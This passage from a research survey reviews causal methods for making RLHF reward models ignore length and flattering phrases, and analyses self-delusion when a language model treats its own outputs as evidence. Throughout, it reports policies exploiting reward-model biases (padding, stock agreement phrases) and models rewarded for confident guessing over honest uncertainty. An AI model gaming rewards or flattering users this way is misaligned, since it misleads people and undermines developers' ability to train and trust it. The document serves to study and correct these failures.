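If the writer of answer B had made the same points in 100 words, the reward model in the example would have scored it 0.9 instead of 1.8, so the model is not invariant to length.

The definition compares two versions of one answer, so it doesn't require long and short answers to have the same average reward. If careful writers produce answers that are both better and longer, an invariant model can still score long answers higher on average. Invariance alone doesn't make a reward model useful, because a model that gives every answer the same score is also invariant.

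Training a reward model to ignore an irrelevant feature is difficult because nobody observes the same response both with and without that feature. A developer can either approximate the missing version and add it to the training data, or enforce a statistical pattern that the model should show if it ignores the feature.

### Changing the training data

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* ("robust reward model"), call a feature an artifact if it affects the choice between responses independently of the prompt. Their examples are length, bold type and stock openings.

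To fix this, they recombine responses already in the dataset. For each prompt, they borrow the winning and losing responses from two other prompts picked at random. With the prompt's own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and they label the prompt's own response the winner, even if it lost the original comparison. The other six pairs contain only borrowed responses, and they label these as ties.

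Suppose the two borrowed responses have 100 and 400 words and are equally useless for the new prompt. The reward model from the example would give the longer one a 71% chance of being preferred. Training on this pair as a tie pulls that probability towards 50%, which lowers the reward for length.

Yet when Liu and colleagues left out the ties, the results hardly changed. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the pairs with one relevant and one irrelevant response, which mainly teach the model to take account of the prompt. The definition of an artifact is also too broad. An insult or a false statement is bad under almost any prompt, but the method labels two responses taken from other prompts as a tie even if one is insulting and the other is polite. This may be partly why accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners, even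 though the average rose. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) edits the responses themselves. Kim and colleagues took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write variants, some with the same content at a different length and others with different content at the same length. If a reference reward model scores a long response A above a shorter response B, but scores A below B once A is rewritten at B's length, then length decided the original comparison. They flagged a pair if more than half of its edits reversed the preference, which happened in 47% of the pairs.

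For each flagged pair, Kim and colleagues trained the new reward model to score B above A′, and to score A above A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. The first label is the weak point because it comes from the reference model rather than a person. They assume that once the lengths match, any remaining preference reflects content, but the reference model could have other biases.

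Their results show more success in removing length bias than in recognising quality. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which means the model went from strongly preferring longer answers to being roughly indifferent to length. The same model scored 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%.

*Crome*, the method in Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from the features that ought to matter. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists what makes an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites good answers to be worse in one of these respects and poor answers to be better. Srivastava and colleagues add ties by pairing answers with an unrelated question, much as RRM does. The loss is

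−Σ log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) − (λ/2) · Σ [log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) + log sigmoid(r₂ − r₁)]

The first sum runs over the original and rewritten pairs and the second over the ties, where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. The tie term is smallest when r₁ and r₂ are equal. The experiments used λ = 1.

Crome doesn't need a list of irrelevant features, which is an advantage because nobody can name them all. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer, but using unrelated questions gave better results on RewardBench. They warn that changing an answer's style can accidentally alter its content.

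The comparison with RRM is not quite fair, because Crome also learns from Gemini's judgements of what makes an answer good. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did the rewriting, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. This drop suggests that the rewriting model's knowledge accounts for a good part of the original lead, although Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters more.

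### Penalising dependence on a named feature

If the developer can name and measure the irrelevant feature, no rewriting is necessary. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by the feature, such as length, and penalise differences between the bins in the distribution of rewards. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P and Q and a family of functions F, its square is

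MMD²(P, Q) = the largest value, over f in F, of (E_P[f] − E_Q[f])²

With a rich enough family, this is zero only if P and Q are identical. The full training loss is

−E[log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))] + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′), summing over pairs of bins m and m′

where P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. Wang, Zhao and colleagues call this the unconditional version. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses.

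They acknowledge that equal distributions are only a necessary condition for invariance, but in many datasets they aren't even necessary. Suppose 100 good answers deserve a reward of 1 and 100 poor ones deserve 0, and a polite phrase appears in 80 of the good answers and 20 of the poor ones. A perfect reward model that ignores the phrase gives an average reward of 0.8 to answers with it and 0.2 to answers without it. The unconditional penalty penalises the model for this difference. The conditional penalty doesn't, because it only compares answers of the same quality, and these all receive the same reward.

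In the sycophancy experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. They trained policies from Llama-3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. The conditional penalty's better result fits the finding by Veitch and colleagues that the right penalty depends on the direction of causation, since the phrase's placement here depended on the label.

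The experiment is less convincing as a test of sycophancy. The user in each prompt suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The penalty removed a stock phrase, but the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would stop a model from agreeing with a mistake.

A second experiment used film, restaurant and shoe reviews, altered so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. After PPO, the conditional penalty nearly always reduced the false association between concept and sentiment the most. On restaurant reviews, it also raised accuracy from 59–79% to 97–99%. But on film reviews that mentioned the concept, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. On shoe reviews, the unconditional penalty barely changed accuracy. A developer would therefore have to try both versions and check how each affects accuracy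 as well as bias.

### Splitting the representation

A penalty works only for features that somebody thought of. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to separate relevant from irrelevant information without naming either. The language model first turns the prompt and response into a vector h. An encoder then maps h to two shorter vectors, a "causal" one, zᶜ, and a "non-causal" one, zⁿ. The reward depends only on zᶜ. The encoder minimises

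L_pref + λ₁·KLᶜ + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·KLⁿ − λ₄·L_adv

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each vector holds, and L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both vectors together. L_adv is the error of an adversary that tries to predict people's choices from zⁿ. As in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's adversarial model, the encoder learns to increase that error, so zⁿ holds little information about the choices.

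This loss doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. Suppose longer answers win more often in the training data, as in the opening example. The preference loss then improves if zᶜ includes length. The adversary drives length out of zⁿ, because length helps to predict the choices. The reconstruction term favours keeping length in one of the two vectors. Together, these terms push length into zᶜ, and the reward model can end up with the same biased score of quality plus 0.3 per hundred words. The method separates what predicts people's choices from what doesn't, which isn't the distinction its name describes.

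The factored reward model did do well in a test with a planted phrase. The experimenters added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, and to 30% of both in testing. Accuracy on dialogue from the familiar datasets fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and only 1.7 for the factored one. But it fell by only 4.0 for InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in a single vector without splitting it, so the limit on information probably explains most of the robustness. A model that can keep only limited information may leave out a phrase that predicts the choices imperfectly. The phrase doesn't express agreement with anything, although the paper presents this as a test of sycophancy.

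*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains that, without assumptions, the data don't determine the hidden factors, because several representations can fit the same observations. It proves that a model can recover the relevant factors under certain conditions, with or without a measured proxy for the spurious ones. It doesn't try to recover the spurious factors, because that would require stronger assumptions.

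Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, make such assumptions openly. They assume that a response's vector is the sum of one part that reflects what the prompt asked for and another that reflects artifacts, and that the artifacts are independent of the prompt. Different responses to one prompt should then share the first part, while their artifacts average out. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's vector from a response, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Its squared error s is low for a response that reflects the prompt well. The reward model's loss becomes

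−log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] )

If the reward model is flexible enough, this is equivalent to training an ordinary one and subtracting k·s from its rewards.

The decoder gave an original answer a lower error than a padded or flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It gave the chosen answer a lower error than the rejected one in only 48.7%, no better than chance. It detects answers that stray from the question, so a false answer that stays on topic can pass. A refusal is the right response to a harmful request but often looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the term off in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data. Even so, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger of their two models.

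The independence assumption is doubtful as well. People who ask for a detailed tutorial get long answers, so length depends on the prompt and the decoder can learn to use it. In a sample of 100 responses, s had almost no correlation with length, which is reassuring for length but is little evidence about other features.

### Gains on benchmarks and gains in use

Reward models are useful only for their effect on a policy. The table compares each method with an ordinary reward model, whose result is given first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses that the reward model has labelled. Best-of-N trains no policy; a fixed model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Length-controlled win rates are statistically adjusted for the length of the answers.

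| Method | Base model and training data | Accuracy of the reward model | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B, 700,000 pairs before recombination | RewardBench 80.6% → 84.2% | DPO: length-controlled win rate 33.5% → 52.5%, raw 41.1% → 43.3% |
| Length edits (Kim and colleagues) | OpenLLaMA-3B, about 412,000 edited pairs | RewardBench 48.6% → 50.6% | PPO: length-controlled 19.0% → 37.2%, raw 28.5% → 32.6% |
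| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B, UltraFeedback | RewardBench 81.2% → 87.8% | Best-of-32: wins 44.8%, loses 21.9% against the ordinary model's picks |
| MMD penalty (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-3 8B, a different dataset for each bias | Not reported | PPO: prompts with the stock phrase in all 50 samples 92.7% → 19.8% |
| Factored representation | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solutions to mathematical problems | Held-out pairs 67.9% → 70.1% | PPO: correct final answers 67.8% → 74.0% |
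| Prompt decoder (Lu and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B, 70,000 pairs | RewardBench 83.2% → 86.8% | Best-of-8: length-controlled 48.3% → 49.9%, raw 41.0% unchanged |

Four of the six methods have some evidence from policy training. This evidence matters because a reward model's benchmark gains may not fully carry over to the trained policy. The prompt decoder improved the RewardBench score by 3.6 points, but the policy's length-controlled win rate rose by only 1.6 points and its raw win rate did not improve.

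The results for InfoRM, a baseline for the factored method, show more clearly that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. On mathematics problems from unfamiliar datasets, InfoRM's pairwise accuracy was 82.5%, against 83.0% for the ordinary reward model. After PPO, the policy trained with InfoRM answered 49.9% of such problems correctly, while the one trained with the ordinary model answered 83.1%. The factored method's policy reached 89.6%, which is 6.5 points above the ordinary model's but only slightly above the strongest rival's.

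RRM's large improvement in length-controlled win rate mostly reflects more concise answers. Its policy wrote about 1,700 characters per answer, compared with 2,400 for the ordinary reward model's policy, and its raw win rate was only 2.2 points higher. Liu and colleagues also tested ODIN, an older method that gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length and then discards the length output. ODIN achieved over three-quarters of RRM's gain in length-controlled win rate, though its raw win rate fell below the ordinary model's. Short answers alone don't guarantee a high length-controlled win rate, however. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a policy trained with ODIN wrote answers as short as those from their own method but had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%.

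RRM is also the only method here that other teams have rerun. On the same 9-billion-parameter base model, its gain on RewardBench ranged from 1.3 to 4.3 points, depending on the training data and the form of the reward model. A difference of two or three points between methods from separate papers is therefore very weak evidence that one method is better.

### Testing a reward model by rewriting

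The definition of invariance suggests a direct test: change one attribute of a response, keep the rest and see how the reward moves. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the target as an average treatment effect,

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where X is the prompt, Y(1) is the response with the attribute and Y(0) is the same response without it. Comparing the average rewards of long and short responses in a dataset doesn't estimate this, because the responses differ in other ways too.

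Asking a language model to rewrite each response comes closer, but the rewriter also changes things it was told to leave alone. Reber and colleagues showed this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with one. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. From this pair, an analyst would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0.

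Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions are free of typos, so the comparison between them gives the correct effect of zero. In general, writing Re(y, w) for response y rewritten to have attribute value w, the estimate averages

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for responses that start with the attribute

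R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for responses that start without it

The double rewrite of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that this is unbiased under two assumptions. The accidental changes must have the same distribution in both directions, and they must add to the reward separately from the attribute. Typo corrections meet both assumptions, but the accidental changes a rewriter makes while altering length may not. Suppose a rewriter cuts answer B from 400 words to 100 without losing anything, and the biased reward model scores it 0.9. Asked to lengthen it again, the rewriter adds a useful example that raises its quality by 0.2, and the score becomes 2.0. The estimated effect of the 300 extra words is then 1.1, but 0.2 of that comes from the example, so the true effect is 0.9. Someone has to read a sample of the rewrites to check for this.

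With that caveat, the method suggests that the problem the other papers set out to solve may be partly overstated. For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of averages suggested, and Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One model, designed to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier one, had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity. The factored paper's length test also relies on averages, reporting that average reward hardly varies between short and long solutions. Those solutions may differ in other ways, so comparing their averages can't establish whether the reward is invariant to length.

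Lu and colleagues used rewrites to lengthen answers and shorten them again, then compared the two versions. The ordinary reward model favoured one version about three times in four, while theirs chose each almost equally often. They then compared a lengthened answer with one that had also drifted off topic. The ordinary model chose the on-topic version 50% of the time and theirs 64%. The second comparison matters as much as the first because a reward model that ignored every attribute would pass any test of invariance. A developer should therefore rewrite attributes that ought to matter, such as accuracy, as well as those that ought not to.

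### Who decides what is irrelevant

None of these methods can find out from the data which features ought to matter. If raters like long answers, a reward model that rewards length is predicting their choices correctly. Training it to stop replaces the raters' judgement with the developer's. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that their model learns "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" refers to what the user believes is true. RRM makes the decision through its definition of an artifact, and Crome leaves it to Gemini. Overruling the raters may be right, particularly where they reward flattery, but it is a choice about values and the developer should record it as one. (If raters in different groups or with different instructions disagree about a feature, part of the problem is the confounding by rater objective that arises during collection.)

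Length is hard to treat as irrelevant because it often matters. A proof needs all its steps, and an answer about drug interactions may need its warnings. Cutting such an answer from 400 words to 100 changes its content, so a 100-word version of the same answer may not exist. Kim and colleagues state that their method assumes a clean separation between content and length.

Even where the separation is clean, invariance may be the wrong target. An invariant reward model gives a concise answer and a padded version of it the same score, but most readers prefer the concise one. The developer wants padding to lower the score, while extra length that adds useful detail should still raise it. With sycophancy, the feature to vary is the user's stated opinion, not the agreement in the answer, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. One can keep a factual question and its correct answer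 fixed, change only the user's stated opinion, and check that the reward stays the same. Neither of the planted-phrase experiments included this test.

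## Treating the model's own outputs as interventions

Another causal problem arises because a language model predicts each word from the preceding text, including words it wrote itself. *Shaking the foundations*, one of the three works that Zhang, Bauer and colleagues cite in support of causal training, explains that a model that has learned to predict experts can wrongly treat its own output as evidence of something only an expert would have known.

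### The two boxes

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. If Θ is the prize's location, A the opened box and O its contents, the causal graph has the arrows Θ → A, Θ → O and A → O.

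The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

so P(prize | A = 1) = 1. This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals the location.

Now let the model choose. It has no information about the location, so it picks a box at random. If it puts its own choice into the same formula, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, and half the time it finds a frog. The random choice had nothing to do with Θ, so the right calculation treats it as an intervention and deletes the arrow from Θ to A. The location stays at 50–50:

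P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. In general, the two ways of updating after an action a and an observation o are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops P(a | θ), so the model learns from the result of its action but not from having taken it. Choosing between the formulas requires knowing the graph. If someone placed the prize only after seeing which box the player had picked, the choice would carry information about its location.

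### Five arms

The problem can persist over many rounds, even when the results contradict the model. The paper's second example is a bandit, a gambling machine with five arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best.

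Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets no reward. The expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm than if it were not (0.6 against 0.1). A failure is a third as likely if arm 3 is best (0.25 against 0.75). A model that conditions on its own pull multiplies the two ratios to get 2, so its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. A model that treats its pull as an intervention uses only the ratio of one third, so the probability falls to about 8%.

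Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each treatment, where arm 1 is the best. Under conditioning, one run repeated arm 3 for the last 18 pulls, one settled on arm 1 and one mostly pulled arm 2. Under intervention, all three runs moved towards arm 1, which received 14 of their 15 pulls in the last five rounds. Six runs are only an illustration, and they don't fit the stated settings well. A model copying this expert pulls any given arm with at most 60% probability, so 18 identical pulls in a row should happen about once in 10,000 attempts.

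Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a much larger version, with 2,000 pulls and 100 trials per setting. They varied how careless the expert was and how often the feedback was wrong. A learner that treated its past pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. One that treated them as the expert's pulls matched the expert in some settings, but in others it picked an arm at random and repeated it forever, with a one in five chance of having picked the right one. A small change in the expert's carelessness or the feedback's error rate could switch this learner from success to failure.

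### Words in a conversation

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Suppose the user supplies the first word, the model the second and the user the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. Let θ stand for whatever the people who wrote the training text knew but the model can't see. The correct belief about θ is then

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

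Ordinary prediction adds the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), which treats the second word as if an informed person had written it. The model's word, x₂, still appears in the last factor, because a user's "no" makes sense only as a reply to something.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the guess makes further statements about Maxwell more probable, and the model repeats its mistake.

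Ortega and colleagues concede that the effect is small when the observations are informative about whatever is hidden. If the best arm in the bandit paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failed pull would multiply the odds that the arm is best by 6 × 1/19, or about 0.3. Even the model that conditions on its own actions would soon leave a bad arm. Similarly, if a user pastes in the paper's title page, the guess about Maxwell hardly matters. The two kinds of prediction differ most when the text is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up.

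### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose training a model with two kinds of signal. In factual teaching, which is ordinary prediction, the model predicts the next observation and the loss is −log P(o), where o is the observation that actually occurs.

Counterfactual teaching applies to actions:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It samples an action of its own from that prediction, and this action enters the history.
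3. The expert, who knows θ and sees the same history, reveals the action ā they would have taken.
4. The loss is −log P(ā). The trainer then discards ā, and the world responds to the model's action.

The penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, regardless of which action the model took. This works because the model sampled every past action without access to θ. In the training histories, those actions give no information about θ beyond what the model had already observed, so a well-trained predictor learns not to treat them as further evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues prove that, if the model is flexible enough, the trained probabilities converge to P(next expert action | do(past actions), past observations).

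Step 3 needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model has just done, so recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the model picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 that time. Every recording shows a prize, so no number of them would teach the model that its own choice can produce a frog.

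A model can learn to imitate an expert from recordings alone if the expert had no hidden information. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B on 32,000 recorded bandit games played by a standard algorithm that chose arms using only the visible history. The model came close to matching the algorithm.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can match the expert's average performance in the long run without asking the expert questions, by acting in the environment and comparing its behaviour with recordings of the expert. This requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden information and that the learner can recover from early mistakes. The guarantee is weaker for learners trained only on recordings, because early errors can affect everything that follows. In a simulated running task, the expert knew the target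 speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Seeing the last five steps worsened the performance of the learner trained on recordings, but did little harm to one that the expert corrected on its own runs.

### Teachers who know too much

Counterfactual teaching makes the model imitate the expert well, which may be the wrong goal. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a room in which opening one door with a known code earns a reward of 1, while opening another, whose position varies, earns 2. The expert can see which door earns 2 and opens it at once. A student that can't see this should enter the code, but the expert never demonstrates that, so the student learns to spread its choices over the other doors.

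A teacher whose advice is always right may even teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this for a task where the student must write a string of T identical binary digits and starts by writing digits at random. The teacher sees the student's last digit in advance and recommends it at every position, so following the recommendations would always succeed. But the student doesn't know the last digit in advance, so from its perspective the recommendation at each position is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Random digits already match that average, so training changes nothing. With ten digits, the student still succeeds only 0.2% of the time.

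This matters in practice for on-policy self-distillation, a recent method related to counterfactual teaching. The student model writes a solution, and a copy of the same model, which is also given extra information such as the correct solution, assigns probabilities to each next token. Training moves the student towards those probabilities. As in counterfactual teaching, the copy's predictions are conditioned on the student's own words.

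Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They first trained it on 800 correct solutions that it had written while it could see the answer, which is like learning from an informed expert's recordings. Its score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct solutions written without seeing the answer left it at 51.0%. They then had the model write its own solutions while a copy that could see the answer scored them, and it still lost about 40% of its original score. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

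AIME has only thirty questions, so the slight rise could be noise, but the falls are too large to be. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the falls to the student expressing less doubt. On a set of difficult problems, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per solution without help and 9 times when given the full solution. A model that has the answer doesn't need to reconsider, and the student copies its confidence without having the answer. This is the imitation gap rather than self-delusion, so having the student write its own text doesn't fix it.

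*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this field and suggests a rule from robotics: extra information for the teacher is safe if the student could work it out from what it will see in use. In one comparison it describes, with a stronger model as teacher, students scored 63.0 on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead trains the informed teacher to earn high reward while staying close to what the student would write.

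### Expecting one's own future mistakes

Douglas and colleagues identify a second failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. Here the hidden variable is how well the player will play later, rather than a fact about the world.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and a developer then asks it for moves typical of winning games. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually spoil the sequence later, so

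P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more diamonds and win every time. It usually doesn't choose the best opening because the players in its training data would have failed to take advantage of it.

Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. Each round doubles the odds of a diamond opening, so its probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy in games of limited length, provided the original players sometimes tried every move.

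The experiments tested both failures on small transformers, not full-scale language models. In the self-delusion test, experts opened a padlock with 15 switches, and the positions of five switches changed from game to game. After retraining on its own attempts, the model's error in predicting whether the lock would open fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining made its predictions more accurate but didn't give it a way to find the code. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model went first. The measure of incoherence fell and then rose again, so it doesn't explain the improvement well.

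### How much of the missing signal RLHF supplies

RLHF also trains a model on its own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason it makes models more capable. The model answers without the expert's hidden knowledge, and a rater responds to that answer. A rater who knows who wrote the paper will mark down the guess about Maxwell, and this feedback gives the model information that no recording of a well-informed writer contains.

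However, RLHF is not counterfactual teaching, because a rating measures how good the answer was, not what an expert would have written instead. It also relies on what the rater knows. If raters can't tell who wrote the paper, they may reward a confident guess over an honest "I don't know", and training will then encourage the guessing it should correct.

The reward model adds a further difficulty because it learns from texts that people have already rated, while the policy goes on to produce new ones. Suppose people rated answers of up to 500 words, and each extra 100 words raised the true reward by 0.3. Readers get tired beyond 500 words, so each extra 100 words then lowers the reward by 0.3. A reward model that extends the original trend scores a 900-word answer 1.2 above a 500-word one and predicts that 77% of raters will prefer it, but only 23% would. The reward model was accurate for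 every length in its training data, so more ratings of the old answers would not reveal the error. A hundred comparisons with the new answers would probably estimate the true percentage to within about 8 points.

Training methods differ in how much fresh information they use.

| Training method | Who wrote the texts | Who judges the current model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Experts | Nobody |
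| Preference training on a fixed dataset | Earlier models, usually | Nobody |
| RLHF with a reward model trained once | The current model | A reward model fitted to older texts |
| RLHF with new ratings in each round | The current model | People, for a sample of the outputs |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | The current model | A program |

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty slows the move to unfamiliar texts but doesn't show how people would rate them. A lab that can't afford continuous rating could send some current outputs to raters at intervals and retrain the reward model when its predictions get worse. It should also keep the older comparisons, since the PRISM-X results suggest that training makes some features rare in later data.

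Even fresh, accurate rewards don't solve the whole problem. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B bandit histories that repeated one action many times, and it usually chose that action again, whatever its reward. Reinforcement learning on the model's own play cut this tendency from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but it stayed high for longer ones. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly didn't repeat actions this way even without this training, though it still explored too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning did better overall in bandits but were more likely to permanently stop choosing the best arm.

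### Tests on current models and agents

More recent tests show that a model's earlier outputs can cause later mistakes, although none isolates self-delusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in their earlier answers. They scored each update separately, so carrying forward a wrong total did not count as a new mistake. Models still made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and this happened with larger models too. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They may also have ignored the history, since their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, and deleting the history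 helped the other models too.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations. A language model judged that 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or code for a different task. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the error disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the unrelated text also contained no false fact about the user's topic to carry over. The earlier replies in the main test came from the recorded chats, so GPT-5.2 had not written them.

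*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes the closest match to the two boxes. The experimenters inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning saying that it had looked at the grid again and that its second-choice move was correct. The agent had seen nothing new. Across 201 cases, that move became its first choice every time if the original favourite had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if the favourite had a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence of similar form had much less effect. The agent treated the inserted claim that it had looked again as if it were an observation.

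Agents produce such claims themselves when they imagine the results of an action before taking it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in a simulated household, much of the benefit of imagining came from restating what the agent already knew. The paper warns that an agent relying on an optimistic simulation may attempt something impossible, such as taking an object from a closed cupboard. If the agent checks the environment first, it can act on an observation instead of an imagined result.

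A sharper test of self-delusion would keep the words the same and vary only their source. If a user who has read the paper says Maxwell wrote it, the model should rely on that in its later answers, but if the model guessed the name itself, it should remain as uncertain about the author as it was before the guess.

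## Training the model to reason about causes

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues' other proposal is that the model itself should reason about causes. The hope is that such a model would also generalise better. Whether it would depends on which ability one means, because people use "causal reasoning" for at least three:

- **Recalling causal facts.** "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" A model can answer because many texts say so.
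- **Applying causal rules to stated premises.** "The season affects the sprinkler and the rain, and both make the pavement slippery. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, does the chance of rain change?" The answer is no, and it would still be no if nonsense words replaced the nouns.
- **Finding causes from data.** "Here are a year's records of sprinkler use, rainfall and slippery pavements. Does the sprinkler make the pavement slippery?" The model has to work this out from the records, or run an experiment.

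Benchmarks separate finding causes and reasoning about known ones more clearly than headlines about the benchmarks do. CLadder, a widely used set of about 10,000 questions from 2023, supplies the causal graph and all the numbers in each question. It therefore measures formal reasoning from given information, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, which comes closer to testing whether a model can find causes. It gives the model a list of correlations and independences, and the model must decide which causal claims follow from them.

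### What a robust agent must know

The best theoretical argument for wanting a model to have causal knowledge comes from Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its task.

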